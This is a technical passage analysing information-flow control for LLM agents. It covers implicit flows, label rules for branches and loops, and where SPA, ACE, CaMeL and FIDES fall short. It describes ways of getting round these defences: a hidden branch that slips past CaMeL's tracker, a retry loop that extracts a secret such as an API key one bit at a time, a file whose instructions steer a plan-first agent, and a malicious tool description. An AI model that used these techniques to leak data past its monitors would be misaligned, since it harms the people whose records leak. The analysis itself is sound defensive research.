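A planner can avoid some of this by passing both addresses and the leave record to the quarantined model and asking for the address that applies. The answer is an ordinary variable that later steps can use, and its label already includes {health} because the record was an input. The choice then depends on the model making a simple comparison correctly.

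### The branch that does not run

So far the leak has come from a step that ran. Staicu and colleagues call this an observable implicit flow, and they use "hidden implicit flow" for information that passes because a step didn't run. A static analysis treats the two alike. A tracker that computes labels during the run has much more trouble with hidden flows, as an example shows that Garby and colleagues trace to J. S. Fenton's work in 1974. Here it is for a single employee, after the model has answered:

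```
t = True
s = True
if medical == "yes":
    t = False
if t:
    s = False
if s:
    post("#cover", "This team needs cover")
```

If the leave is medical, `t` becomes false, the second branch doesn't run, `s` stays true and the plan posts. If the leave is a holiday, `t` stays true, `s` becomes false and the plan posts nothing. The plan does the same thing as the original branch, using two extra variables.

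Suppose a dynamic tracker maintains a pc and raises a variable's label whenever an assignment runs, but does nothing about assignments that don't run:

| Step | Medical leave | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| `t = True`, `s = True` | both public | both public |
| `if medical == "yes"` | true, pc is {health} | false |
| `t = False` | runs, `t` becomes {health} | doesn't run, `t` stays public |
| `if t` | false | true, pc is public |
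| `s = False` | doesn't run, `s` stays public | runs, `s` stays public |
| `if s` | true, pc is public | false |
| `post(…)` | allowed | doesn't run |

The tracker reports no violation in either run, yet the channel shows a message exactly when the leave is medical. In both runs, `s` ends up labeled public even though its value matches the secret. The tracker applied its rules correctly to each step it observed, but it did not account for the assignment in the other column, which it did not observe.

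The static analysis doesn't need to know the value of `medical`. At the first branch, `t` is {health} after the arm that assigns it and public if the arm doesn't run, and the guard is {health}, so the merge rule gives

label(t) = {health} ⊔ public ⊔ {health} = {health}

The second branch has `t` as its guard, so its pc is {health} and `s` becomes {health} by the same rule. The third branch has `s` as its guard, which puts `post` under a pc of {health}, and the checker refuses the plan. (A planner could not write this plan for SPA at all, because it changes variables inside branches.)

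Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL, a leading agent defence by Debenedetti and colleagues, has the same gap as the dynamic tracker. CaMeL follows Willison's division between a planner and a quarantined model. The planner writes Python code, and a custom interpreter runs it and tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL blocks an email sent directly inside a branch that tests a secret bank balance, but it raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. In their version of Fenton's example, a variable called `rich` finishes the run labelled public, with a value equal to the secret, and the email goes out.

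Their paper presents a rival system, but the claim is specific enough to check against CaMeL's interpreter. They also found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted after the plan inserted it into a string. They attribute such errors partly to the lack of a formal definition of CaMeL's label rules. The interpreter's code is in effect the only statement of those rules, so there is nothing to check it against.

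It is less clear how often the gap would matter. An attacker can't easily exploit it by planting text in a leave note, because CaMeL's planner writes the code without reading the note. The leak would have to come from code that the planner wrote for its own reasons, and Fenton's two variables look contrived. One variable is enough, however:

```
all_clear = True
if medical == "yes":
    all_clear = False
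if all_clear:
    post("#cover", "No cover needed")
```

A model could easily write this to reassure the team. When the leave is a holiday, the assignment in the branch doesn't run, so `all_clear` stays public and the tracker allows the post. When the leave is medical, the plan posts nothing. Readers of #cover can therefore infer the type of leave from whether a post appears. They don't need Fenton's second variable, which adds a public copy of the secret that the plan can use for any purpose.

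Staicu and colleagues looked for hidden flows in 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems and found them in only five. An analysis that ignored hidden flows still detected every problem, and taint analysis was enough for most of the programs. This is some evidence that the gap is small in practice, but only 17 of the programs leaked information. In the other 39, untrusted input reached a dangerous operation. Detecting some of the leaks that threatened users' privacy required following observable implicit flows. Staicu and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative. An agent that reads personnel records and decides what to do about them probably branches on private data more often than a typical JavaScript library.

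### Stopping the run

A dynamic tracker can avoid Fenton's leak by refusing to raise the label. Austin and Flanagan proposed this in 2009, and researchers call it the no-sensitive-upgrade or no-high-upgrade rule. An assignment to x may run only if

pc ⊑ label(x)

where label(x) is the label that x already has. Otherwise the tracker stops the run. In Fenton's plan, `t` is public when the medical run reaches `t = False` under a pc of {health}, so the run ends there. The holiday run never reaches that assignment and finishes without posting. The channel is empty in both cases.

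The tracker stops the run instead of marking `t` as {health} and continuing, because the mark would protect only this run. In the holiday run, `t` would still be public, and a public guard on `t` could reveal the secret. The tracker can't raise the label in a run that isn't happening, so it has to prevent the two runs from ending up with different labels. Garby and colleagues build this rule into their own language, extend it to the planner's conversation, and identify its absence as the flaw in CaMeL.

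The tracker also stops runs that would have done no harm. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues (2015), in *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, point out that the rule ends a program even if the program never uses the variable again, as when a plan sets `t` in the medical branch and no later step reads it. For an agent, this can be worse than refusing to start the plan, because a plan that goes through ten employees might stop at the fourth, after it has sent messages about the first three.

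A plan can avoid the halt by raising the label before the branch in every run. If the plan marked `t` and `s` as {health} at the start, the assignments would satisfy the rule, and the tracker would stop the medical run only at the post. Staicu and colleagues used a tool that inserts these label upgrades automatically. Most of their programs needed none, but one needed 28.

Austin and Flanagan later proposed a milder rule, permissive-upgrade. The tracker lets the assignment run but marks the variable "partially leaked", and stops the program only if it goes on to use the variable. In Fenton's plan, the tracker stops the medical run one step later, at `if t`. Austin and Flanagan worked out the rule for two labels, low and high, and indicated how to extend it to combinations of such pairs, which would cover sets of categories such as {health, pay}. Bichhawat and colleagues extended it to any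 lattice.

A hybrid monitor avoids the problem by examining the code in the arm that doesn't run. Where the arms meet, it raises the label of every variable that either arm could assign, much as the static merge rule does. *First-order Gradual Information Flow Types with Gradual Guarantees* (2020) describes a variant that raises the labels before the branch starts. On a small test program, this variant was more precise than no-sensitive-upgrade and as precise as permissive-upgrade, but less precise than traditional hybrid monitors. When the program fixed a variable's label in advance, the variant was the least precise and stopped at the first branch.

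All these approaches keep Fenton's message out of the channel, but they stop the plan at different points:

| Method | Medical leave | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Raise labels on executed assignments only | posts the message | finishes |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | stops at `t = False` | finishes |
| Permissive-upgrade | stops at `if t` | finishes |
| Hybrid monitor | stops at `post` | finishes |
| Static analysis | never starts | never starts |

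With the three middle methods, anyone who can tell that the run stopped early still learns that the leave was medical. The static analysis gives the same result in both cases. A hybrid monitor also needs the text of the branch not taken, which is available when the plan is written in advance but not when the agent chooses each step as it goes.

### Refusing harmless branches

Static analysis pays for this by refusing plans that reveal nothing, such as the one in which both arms of the medical branch post the same message. To accept that plan, the checker would have to establish that the two arms look the same from outside. For arbitrary programs no algorithm can always decide this. A checker could at least compare the text of the arms and accept identical ones, though SPA does not, and a small difference in the order of two calls would defeat the comparison. The planner has a simpler remedy,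 which is to move the call below the branch:

```
if medical == "yes":
    notify_occ_health("Please contact the support team")
post("#cover", "This team needs cover")
```

The pc is public again at the last line, so the post passes. But SPA's planner gets only one attempt, so it has to write the plan this way from the start.

Rewriting doesn't help when the guard's label is too high. Suppose a plan reads Ana's leave record and posts a notice in #cover if `record.department == "support"`. Everyone knows Ana's department, but SPA gives every field the label of the whole record, so the guard is labeled {health} and the checker refuses the post. The same happens with a guard that is always true, such as a test of whether the record exists when every employee has one. The checker uses the labels of the values a guard compares, and those labels don't show whether the result was already known.

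These labels build up in longer-running programs. Staicu and colleagues found that tracking implicit flows as well as explicit ones increased label creep by more than 40% and meant tracking about 2.5 times as many operations. Agent plans are much shorter than most of those programs, and many have no branches on tool results. When Girrens and Wang classified the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, messaging, travel and banking work, they found only nine in which a condition decides whether a later action happens. Any refusals caused by the pc rule would be concentrated in tasks like those nine, where the user asks the agent to check something and act only if it finds a particular answer.

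## Loops, retries and runs that stop early

The loop in the cover plan gave the checker no trouble, because the staff list is public and no pass through the loop uses anything left over from an earlier pass. Suppose the personnel system also has a tool that lists everyone on medical leave, and the planner uses it:

```
on_leave = list_medical_leave("support")     # {health}
for person in on_leave:
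    post("#cover", "This team needs cover")
```

The plan has no `if`, and it posts only literals. But the list determines how often the body runs, so the channel shows one message for each person on medical leave. The checker therefore treats a loop like a branch and adds the label of the collection to the pc:

pc′ = pc ⊔ label(collection)

The body of this loop runs under the label {health}, so the checker blocks the post. In a `while` loop, the body's label comes from the condition instead of the collection.

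SPA gives each list one label that covers both its length and its contents. If a tool returned one leave record for every member of the team, anyone could predict the number of records from the public staff list, but a loop over the records would still raise the pc to {health}. The planner can avoid this by looping over the public names and fetching each record inside the loop, as the cover plan does.

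### Labels that spread from pass to pass

Variables can also carry labels from one pass to the next. In this plan, `a`, `b` and `c` all start out public, and so does the number of passes, `n`:

```
for i in range(n):
    post("#cover", c)
    c = b
    b = a
    a = get_leave(i)                         # {health}
```

The fourth pass publishes the first record, because each pass moves a record along by one variable, from `a` to `b` to `c`. A checker that read the loop body only once would accept the plan, because the first pass posts `c` before reading any record and ends with health data only in `a`.

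To find the leak, the checker has to go through the body again, each time starting from the labels that the previous pass produced:

| Pass | `c` when the plan posts it | `c` afterwards | `b` afterwards | `a` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | public | public | public | {health} |
| 2 | public | public | {health} | {health} |
| 3 | public | {health} | {health} | {health} |
| 4 | {health}, refused | {health} | {health} | {health} |

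Pass 4 changes no label, so no later pass would either. The labels have reached a fixpoint and hold however many times the loop runs.

After each pass, the checker joins every variable's new label with the label it had at the start of the pass. It needs both because the loop may stop after any pass, or never start. The join also means that labels can only rise, which limits how long the analysis can take. Let V be the number of variables that keep their values from one pass to the next, and let h be the height of the lattice, the largest number of times a label can rise before it reaches the top. With the categories health and pay, h is 2, since a label can go from public to {health} to {health, pay}. Every pass except the last raises at least one label, and there are at most V × h rises in total, so

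number of passes ≤ V × h + 1

With health as the only category, the limit for this plan is 3 × 1 + 1 = 4 passes, and the plan needs all 4. Adding pay as a second category raises the limit to 7, but the plan still needs only 4. When labels are sets of categories, V + 1 passes are always enough, because each category spreads independently and the shortest chain by which it reaches a variable never visits the same variable twice. A plan with twenty such variables would need at most 21 passes over a few lines of text, which takes almost no time compared with one call to a model.

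The checker can also solve the problem as a search for a path. It draws a node for each source, variable and sink, and an arrow from x to y wherever a line of the body uses x to compute y. For this plan, the graph is

get_leave → a → b → c → #cover

A leak is a path in the graph from a source to a sink that isn't cleared to receive the source's data. Each extra pass of the fixpoint method follows at least one more arrow in the graph. The graph ignores the order of the lines, which is mostly right for a loop because every line eventually runs after every other line.

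The graph check is too strict when a loop body overwrites a value before using it. If a plan reads a leave record into `a`, replaces it with the canteen menu and then posts `a`, the graph still has a path from the record to the channel. A line-by-line analysis that replaces the record's label with the menu's would accept the plan. Li and colleagues say that their fixpoint method "nearly corresponds" to Warshall's algorithm, a standard way to find every pair of nodes connected by a path.

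### ACE's rule for repetition

ACE checks plans in a small language with three constructs, which Li and colleagues take from Denning. A program can be a single flow from some inputs to some outputs, one program followed by another, or a program S repeated any finite number of times, written [S]. The repeated program is secure if S is secure under the labels at the fixpoint. Because the rule ignores how many times the loop runs, ACE would reject the three-variable plan even with `range(3)`, where the loop would end before publishing anything.

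To translate a `for` loop, ACE adds the loop's index as an extra input to every flow in the body. The three-variable plan becomes roughly this:

```
repeat:
    i       <- n
    #cover  <- i, c
    c       <- i, b
    b       <- i, a
    a       <- get_leave(i)
```

If `n` were secret, `i` would inherit its label and pass it to every line. `while` loops and `if` statements work the same way, with the condition as the extra input. ACE therefore treats guards as sources. Each guard is one more argument that the tool must have clearance to receive, so ACE doesn't keep a separate pc. Nested guards accumulate because the translation applies the same step to each inner loop or branch.

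A `while` loop can combine both ways of spreading labels, because its condition may change during the loop:

```
i = 0
searching = True
while searching:
    post("#cover", "Still checking")
    searching = no_medical_leave(i)          # {health}
    i = i + 1
```

On the first pass, `searching` is public and the post looks harmless. By the second pass, `searching` has the label {health}, and `post` gets the same label because `searching` is the guard. ACE's analysis would rightly reject the plan, because the number of messages reveals how far down the staff list the first person on medical leave is.

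ACE restricts loops to keep this analysis simple. A `for` loop may only count through a range of integers, a `while` condition must be a single variable, and neither kind of loop may contain `break`. The ban on `break` matters most for security. Suppose a loop exits early when it finds somebody on medical leave, and otherwise posts "Checked one more" at the end of each pass. The post isn't inside the `if`, so ACE wouldn't add the guard to it, but whether the post runs still depends on the guard. Without `break`, a decision affects only the lines inside its own branch or loop, unless the run never finishes.

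The possibility that a loop never runs needs some care:

```
note = read_payslip("Ana")                   # {pay}
for i in range(n):
    note = read_leave(i)                     # {health}
notify_occ_health(note)
```

If `n` is zero, occupational health receives Ana's payslip. ACE's rule for a tool call replaces the label of the variable that receives the result, so a checker that processed these lines in order would label `note` {health} and accept the last call. Joining in the labels from before the loop prevents this. The graph search also prevents it, because it still finds the path from `read_payslip` through `note` to occupational health.

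A branch raises the same problem if only one arm reads a new record into `note`. ACE lists a branch's assignments one after another and runs no fixpoint on them, so an implementation that followed the published rules literally would accept that plan too. The code is worth testing on this case.

### Why SPA needs only one pass

SPA's checker goes through a loop body once. This is enough because Girrens and Wang's language carries nothing over from one pass to the next. A loop body, like a branch, can't change outside variables or pass its own to later steps, and it must define a variable before using it. Each pass therefore starts with only the current item and the variables from outside the loop, all with their labels unchanged, so a second pass would compute the same labels as the first.

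A planner can't write the three-variable plan in this language. The plan's first line needs a `c` from outside the loop, and its second line would have to overwrite that `c`.

The same rules prevent an SPA plan from keeping a running total. Suppose the manager asks how many people in support are on medical leave. An ACE plan can add one to `total` inside a branch, and `total` is then labelled {health}. An SPA plan can examine each record in a loop, but nothing after the loop can use the results. It also can't keep track of the latest return date or collect the names of people who need cover.

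SPA's instructions to the planner suggest using the quarantined model for simple aggregation when no tool does it. That works if one tool returns the whole team's records, since the plan can pass them all to a single model call that counts them. If `read_leave` accepts only one name at a time, the planner would have to write a separate line for each person, but the names aren't available until `list_staff` runs. The deployer would then need to add a tool that fetches all the records or one that does the counting. A counting tool is probably better, because models can miscount.

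### Runs that stop early

After a loop, the pc returns to its old value. That is only safe if the loop always ends. Consider an agent that waits for Ana to return:

```
waiting = True
while waiting:
    waiting = still_on_leave("Ana")          # {health}
post("#cover", "Support is back to full strength")
```

The post comes after the loop and contains only a literal, so the pc rule accepts it. But the message can't appear until Ana's leave has ended, and it never appears if she doesn't return. ACE's rule for repetition assumes a finite number of passes, and under that assumption nothing is wrong with the plan. SPA has no `while` loop, only loops over existing collections, so a run can hang only inside a tool or model call.

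A run can also stop because a tool crashes or because a tracker refuses a step. If the cause depends on a secret, whether the run's later steps happen also depends on it. Most formal guarantees permit this leak. Smith's definition of noninterference compares two runs only if both finish, and researchers call such a guarantee termination-insensitive. The guarantee that Garby and colleagues prove for their agent language also covers probabilities, but it makes the same exception, allowing a secret to affect whether a run finishes but nothing else.

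The model treats a failed label check as a run that doesn't finish, just like an endless loop. Someone watching an agent can tell the two apart, because an agent that hits an error usually reports it within seconds, while nobody can be certain that a silent program will never finish. The exception for runs that don't finish therefore permits more leakage from agents than it appears to.

To close the gap, the checker would have to assume that any loop with a private condition might not end and that any tool call with private arguments might fail, and raise the pc for every step after that. In the cover plan, where the first leave record comes early, the agent could then post nothing, even if the text and the decision to post were public.

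Whether a run finishes reveals only one bit, but a run that produces public output along the way can also reveal where it stopped. Suppose a plan goes through seven employees, posts each name after checking it, and may crash on any of the records. The posts then show where the run stopped. There are eight possible outcomes, counting a run that finishes, which amounts to three bits. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues made the general point in the title of a 2008 paper that Garby and colleagues cite, *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*.

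ACE stops a slow tool and reports the failure to the process that runs the plan. If the plan can act on that report, the report needs a label too, because a tool may be slow only on certain records. ACE's three constructs don't include failures, so its analysis has no rule for labeling the report.

### How a retry loop extracts a whole secret

When a model makes a syntax error or misreads a data format, the agent usually sends the error message back to the planner and asks for a new program. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL does this in ordinary Python code, outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each retry starts with a clean set of labels, even though the planner wrote the new program in response to how the last one failed.

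To see why this matters, suppose Ana will return on one of the next eight days, and someone outside can choose the programs but learns only whether the tracker stopped each one. The first program contains

```
if return_day > 4:
    post("#cover", "x")
```

The tracker blocks the post whenever the condition is true, and the block answers the question. If Ana returns on day 6, three attempts are enough to find out:

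| Attempt | Condition | Result | Days still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return_day > 4` | stopped | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | `return_day > 6` | finished | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | `return_day > 5` | stopped | 6 |

Nothing appears in the channel, and each attempt on its own satisfies a termination-insensitive guarantee. A secret with N possible values takes log₂ N attempts to reveal, rounded up. An API key of 20 letters and digits has 62²⁰ possible values, too many to guess, but 120 such attempts would reveal it.

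The method works only if the outer loop detects that an attempt stopped, changes the question and stores the answers without labelling them. Repeating the same program helps only if its behaviour can vary, as when a quarantined model sometimes misreads the record. The most frequent answer is then more reliable than any single one.

An accidental leak is more likely than a deliberate search, and it needs only one retry. Suppose the planner's first program reads the date of Ana's operation and fails because her record doesn't mention one. The planner then rewrites the program for someone who isn't having an operation, and the new version posts "No cover needed". The planner wrote those words itself, so the tracker treats them as public.

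Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL censors what passes from one attempt to the next but gives no formal guarantee. Censorship can keep the text of a leave note out of an error message, but it can't hide that the attempt failed, because the planner needs that information to try again.

A tracker could extend its labels to the outer loop. The failure depended on Ana's record, so the failure report would be labelled {health}, as would the planner's conversation and any program the planner wrote next. That program would start under a pc of {health} and could not post to #cover, so the retry would be safe but could not complete the task.

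### A single attempt, or practice on artificial data

SPA avoids the problem by never retrying. Its planner gets no feedback from the format check, the flow check or the run itself. Only the ban on feedback from the run is needed to protect secrets. The results of the two earlier checks depend on the plan's text, the labels and the policies, none of which contains anything from a leave record, so a planner could revise a rejected plan repeatedly without learning anything about Ana. If the checker is sound and the policies are correct, a plan that passes is safe however many attempts it took. Girrens and Wang's ban on these retries is easier to understand given that hand-written policies probably contain mistakes.

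Stopping a run without a retry does reduce the number of completed tasks. When Girrens and Wang ran SPA with the flow check off and the planner working directly with the installed tools, about 81% of runs reached execution. The rest failed before any tool ran, presumably because most of their plans were malformed, and a second attempt might have fixed some of them.

Randori, an agent by Garby and colleagues, keeps the retries but moves them away from real data. In a practice phase, the planner writes a program, runs it against an artificial state and revises it after each failure. The tools' answers during practice come from that state, so the planner can read them without picking up any restrictive label. The agent runs the program on the real world only after it works. The whole loop runs inside their tracked language, so there is no outer layer where labels can disappear.

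Practice also prevents duplicate messages. If a program sends messages about three employees and crashes on the fourth, a live retry may send the first three again. The duplicates annoy people and show readers of the channel that something about the fourth record caused a failure.

The practice phase does not guarantee that the live run will finish. Garby and colleagues say that it neither catches nor raises information-flow errors, so a program can pass the practice phase and then have its first real post refused. Real records may also contain values the artificial ones lack, such as a return date of "the 14th, if the stitches hold". More realistic artificial records would help, but they can't be real records with the names changed, because failures during practice would then depend on somebody's health data, and the planner would see those failures.

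Practicing on artificial records gives the planner more to learn from than SPA's single attempt, while still keeping real data out of its view. An agent could combine the two approaches by rehearsing an SPA plan on artificial records, letting the planner correct it, and sending the final version through the static check.

Neither approach controls what happens outside the agent. If a company puts SPA behind a job queue that resubmits failed requests, the queue becomes an untracked retry loop. Retries are also untracked when a manager sees an error and rewords the request.

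### Whether SPA's own halt is a leak

SPA's interpreter ends a request if a plan uses a field that doesn't exist, if a value doesn't match its declared format or if a tool fails. Girrens and Wang present this as failing closed, meaning that the system stops instead of trying to repair the plan. But the failure may depend on private data:

```
record = read_leave("Ana")
notify_occ_health(record.operation.date)
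post("#cover", "Leave records checked")
```

The static check accepts this plan because occupational health may receive {health} and the post is a literal under a public pc. If Ana's record has no operation, the second line fails and the message never appears. Two runs that differ only in health data therefore look different to people reading #cover, so the halt is a channel. A termination-insensitive guarantee would permit this channel, because one of the two runs doesn't finish.

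A loop makes the leak worse. If the plan repeats these steps for everyone in support and posts each name after the notification, every name it posts belongs to someone whose record contains an operation date.

SPA's instructions reduce the risk by telling the planner to check that an optional part of a value exists before reading anything inside it. A plan that follows this advice puts the notification in a branch and the post after the branch, so the post runs either way. The planner can't protect against other failures so easily. For example, the occupational health system might reject a date in the past, or a tool might exceed its time limit on an unusually long note.

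The halt may also affect the next request. SPA stores a run's results only if the run succeeds, and on the next request the planner receives notes about stored results and a list of completed requests. If Ana's record caused a halt, the entries for that run would presumably be missing. The planner could then write a different plan because of something in her record, although SPA treats the planner as having received no private data. This leak works like the retry channel but is slower, because the next attempt is the user's next request.

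One remedy would be to skip the failed step and any step that uses its result, then carry on with the rest of the plan. The channel would then look the same whatever the record contained. But the agent would announce "Leave records checked" even when occupational health had never received the date.

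## What changes when the model chooses the next step at run time

SPA's static check assumes that the planner has seen nothing private, which is why a failed run can affect the next request. This is one of the check's five assumptions, and many agents violate at least one. Some violations make the check unsound, meaning it may accept a plan that leaks. Others only make it less precise, so it rejects more safe plans.

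| Assumption | Practice that breaks it | Effect on an unmodified check |
|---|---|---|
| The planner finishes the whole plan before any tool reads data | Interleaved planning | Unsound |
| The planner has seen nothing more sensitive than the request | Replanning after a result | Unsound |
| The checker knows which tool each step calls | A tool name computed at run time | Less precise, if the checker considers every candidate |
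| | Tools discovered during the run | Unsound |
| Guards are expressions that the checker can read | A quarantined model that decides a branch | Less precise |
| The analysis covers every retry and every revised plan | A retry loop outside the tracked program | Unsound |

### When the branch is inside the model

Suppose an interleaved agent has just read Ana's note and asks to call `post("#cover", "This team needs cover")`. A checker that treated this call as a one-line plan would find two literals and no guard, so the pc would be public and the call would pass. In the cover plan, the same decision was written out as `if medical == "yes"`, but here it happens inside the model, so there is no guard for the pc rule to apply to.

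Literals are a second problem, because SPA and ACE give everything the planner writes the label of the request. That label is correct only if the planner has read only the request. A planner with Ana's note in its conversation could write the literal "Ana is recovering well and returns on the 14th", and the checker would treat it as public.

The checker avoids both errors if it starts the pc and every literal at the context label, which is the join of the labels of everything in the planner's conversation. Garby and colleagues do this for code that a planner writes during a run. Their interpreter executes the code under the label of the conversation that produced it, so their guarantee holds whatever the model writes. The labels become less precise, because once the planner has read Ana's note, everything it writes has the label {health}, including a message about the canteen.

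A planner can choose steps one at a time without causing the leak if it sees only the names of stored results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper on FIDES, describes such a planner. After a call to `read_leave`, it would receive a name such as `#read_leave_0`, which it could pass to another tool. Its choices can depend only on the request, so leave records don't affect which calls it makes, and a checker could examine each call as it arrived without missing anything.

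Such a planner can complete only what the FIDES paper calls data-independent tasks, in which the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer are correct whatever the data contains. Sending Ana's note to occupational health is one, but the cover request isn't, because the correct sequence includes a post only for some records. A plan-first agent can still handle the cover request by writing the branch into the plan, whose text is the same for all records. But in an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, and the planner can't write out the steps until it has seen the list. Requests like this are a good reason to interleave planning with tool calls.

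A plan-first agent loses its protection if it replans after seeing a result. Suppose its first plan fetches Ana's record, and the planner reads the record and writes a second plan to arrange cover until the 14th. The date is now a literal in the second plan, so a checker that treated this plan like the first would let the agent post it. A retry after an error also makes the new plan depend on a result, even if the planner learns only that the last attempt failed.

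A deployer can also break the assumption by accident. ACE has an optional field that describes the planner's surroundings and the kinds of tools to expect. Li and colleagues require this text to come from a trusted source and to contain no tool output. If a deployer filled it with today's absence list, the planner would read health data before writing the plan, and ACE would still give the plan the same label as the request.

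### Tools the checker cannot name

A plan might ask a quarantined model where to send Ana's note and then call whichever tool the model names:

```
tool = quarantined_model("Which system should get this?", record)
result = call(tool, record)
```

If the checker knows that `tool` must be one of t₁ to tₙ, it can require the call to be safe for all of them:

pc ⊔ label(tool) ⊔ label(record) ⊑ clearance(tᵢ) for every i

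The result gets the label on the left joined with the baselines of all n tools. The test includes the label of `tool` because the choice of tool reveals something about the record, just as a guard does.

This rule is sound but strict. With `notify_occ_health` and `post` as the candidates, the checker refuses the call because of `post`, even if the model would always have chosen `notify_occ_health`. The planner could instead write a separate branch for each tool, with suitable arguments, but the pc rule would still block a fixed message to #cover.

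The rule needs a complete list of candidates, but some agents search a directory during the run and connect to whatever they find, so the list isn't available at the time of the check. The safe default is to give an unknown tool a public clearance and a baseline containing every label, so that the agent can send it nothing private and can pass its results only to tools with the highest clearance. Treating a missing policy as permission would be unsound. ACE avoids the problem by matching the plan to installed tools before execution starts. A tool installed during execution can't be used until the next request.

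### Guards that a model computes

The cover plan already contains a guard of this kind. The checker can inspect the comparison with "yes", but not how the quarantined model turns a leave note into an answer. This doesn't affect soundness, because the answer's label is the join of the labels of everything the model received. The guard therefore raises the pc far enough whatever the model does with its input.

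The checker loses precision. A more elaborate analysis could clear a harmless written guard, such as the earlier test of Ana's department, by comparing the field with the public staff list, but it has no comparable way to analyze a prompt.

The answer's label is correct only if the checker accounts for every input. If the agent reused one conversation for several calls to the quarantined model, Ana's note would still be in it when the model answered a later question about the canteen menu, and that answer would get a label that was too low. Garby and colleagues' language prevents this because its function for quarantined calls runs each prompt in an empty conversation.

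### A plan that takes its instructions from a file

A model-computed guard lets private or untrusted data choose a branch, but only from the branches that the planner wrote. This restriction means little if the planner writes one for every tool. Garby and colleagues saw CaMeL do so on a task in AgentDojo's simulated bank, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner can't see the file, so it wrote a small interpreter with a case for each tool. An office version might look like this:

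```
text = read_file("handover.txt")
steps = quarantined_model("List the steps in this text", text)
for step in steps:
    if step.tool == "read_leave":
        read_leave(step.name)
    if step.tool == "post":
        post(step.channel, step.message)
```

The plan is complete before any tool runs, as a plan-first agent requires, but it lets whoever wrote the file choose almost everything, including the calls, their order and their arguments.

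A plan-first agent normally resists many injected instructions because its plan doesn't contain the tool the attacker needs. Garby and colleagues put 97 of the banking tests' 144 combinations of task and attack in this category. In two of the 97, both on the file task, the attack still succeeded when CaMeL ran without its policy checks.

The label rules still apply to such a plan. If other people can edit the file, its text is untrusted, and so is the pc in every branch, so the checker would refuse any tool that requires trusted input. If the file contained health data, the pc would be {health} and the post would fail. No attack from this group succeeded in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed with CaMeL's policy checks on.

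Refusing those calls also prevents the agent from completing the task, because the user asked it to follow the file's instructions. Garby and colleagues' agent could complete banking tasks of this kind only when its planner was allowed to mark the file's contents as trusted.

This plan discards whatever `read_leave` returns. If it kept the results and used a model to choose the next step on each iteration, it would be an interleaved agent.

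### The agent loop as a program

An interleaved agent has no plan, but the loop that runs it is a program, and a checker can analyze that program instead. The FIDES paper models the loop as a series of turns in which the planner queries the model, makes a tool call or finishes. In outline, the loop is:

```
context = request                            # public
while True:
    step = planner(context)
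    if step.tool == "finish":
        break
    result = run(step.tool, step.arguments)
    context = context + [step, result]
```

Here `run` stands for whichever tool the model names. The checker can replace it with one branch per installed tool. Suppose there are three:

```
    if step.tool == "list_staff":
        result = list_staff(step.arguments)
    elif step.tool == "read_leave":
        result = read_leave(step.arguments)  # baseline {health}
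    elif step.tool == "post":
        result = post(step.arguments)
```

Now SPA's rule for tool calls, together with the merge and fixpoint rules for branches and loops, gives every variable a label:

| Pass | `context` at the start | `step` | Call to `post` | `context` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | public | public | allowed | {health} |
| 2 | {health} | {health} | refused | {health} |

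On the first pass, the planner has read only the request. One branch calls `read_leave`, and the merge rule joins the labels from all the branches, so `result` gets the label {health} and passes it to `context`. On the second pass, the planner reads that context, so its answer is also labeled {health}. The guards test that answer, so the pc inside every branch is {health} too. `context` is the only variable that carries over between passes, and its label doesn't rise again.

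The same calculation works for any set of tools. Let q be the label of the request and b(t) the baseline of tool t. At the fixpoint, the context label is

c* = q ⊔ b(t₁) ⊔ … ⊔ b(tₙ)

One pass is enough to reach it, and a second confirms it, because every result goes straight into the context. The checker accepts the loop only if

c* ⊑ clearance(t) for every installed tool t

Every tool must have clearance for anything that any tool can return. #cover lacks that clearance, so the checker always refuses the public post, even when the request is to post today's canteen menu, which involves no leave record.

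A plan-first check would accept the menu request, because its two-line plan shows that `read_leave` never runs. The loop analysis uses only the list of tools, so its verdict applies to the whole installation. If the company adds a tool that reads payslips, c* rises to {health, pay}, and the agent can no longer send anything to occupational health, whatever the request. ACE's rule makes this worse by giving each result the tool's entire clearance. c* then includes the clearance of every tool, and the loop passes only if all the clearances are the same.

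The analysis is correct for the loop as a program, because it has to cover every possible planner, including one that reads Ana's record and then posts about it. But it is too strict for the run in which the agent fetches a menu and posts it. A tracker that computes the context label during the run can allow that post, because the label stays public until the agent reads something private.

Giving the agent fewer tools would also help. Li and colleagues describe an earlier system, IsolateGPT, whose planner drafts a detailed plan from the request and then keeps only the list of apps that the plan mentions. The agent can call only those apps. A checker that analyzed the loop with such a list would pass the menu request, because the list would contain only a menu tool and `post`. It would still reject the cover request, which needs both `read_leave` and `post`.

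The list would have to come from trusted information. IsolateGPT's planner reads the apps' descriptions, and Li and colleagues showed that one malicious description could make the planner leave out a competing app.

### Treating the model's choice as public

The checker could also allow the public post by cutting the link between `context` and `step`, so that the planner's answer counts as public whatever the planner has read. But the answer includes the arguments of the next call, so a planner that has read Ana's note can copy it into a message. The checker would then miss explicit flows as well as implicit ones.

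A milder version treats only the choice of tool as public and keeps the labels on the arguments. The arguments don't exist until the run, so the agent has to compare their labels with the tool's clearance at each call. After reading a leave record, the agent could still post a separately stored menu, because the menu's label is public, but it could not post the record.

This compromise is close to explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES formally guarantees. Suppose the agent has a tool, `post_cover_notice`, that takes no arguments and puts a standard notice in #cover. The agent reads that Ana is having an operation and calls the tool. To test for explicit secrecy, we replay the agent's calls on different data, in which Ana is on holiday. The tool posts the same notice whatever her record contains, so the public results match and the run passes.

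Noninterference compares what the agent would have done with each set of data. With the holiday record, it would not have called the tool and the channel would have been empty, so the agent violates noninterference. Explicit secrecy holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it misses this leak, which occurs through the agent's choice of calls.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* defends explicit secrecy as a practical compromise. Once an agent has made any call that may read secret data, noninterference would effectively ban every tool that may write public data. The paper notes that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones, also enforce only explicit secrecy.

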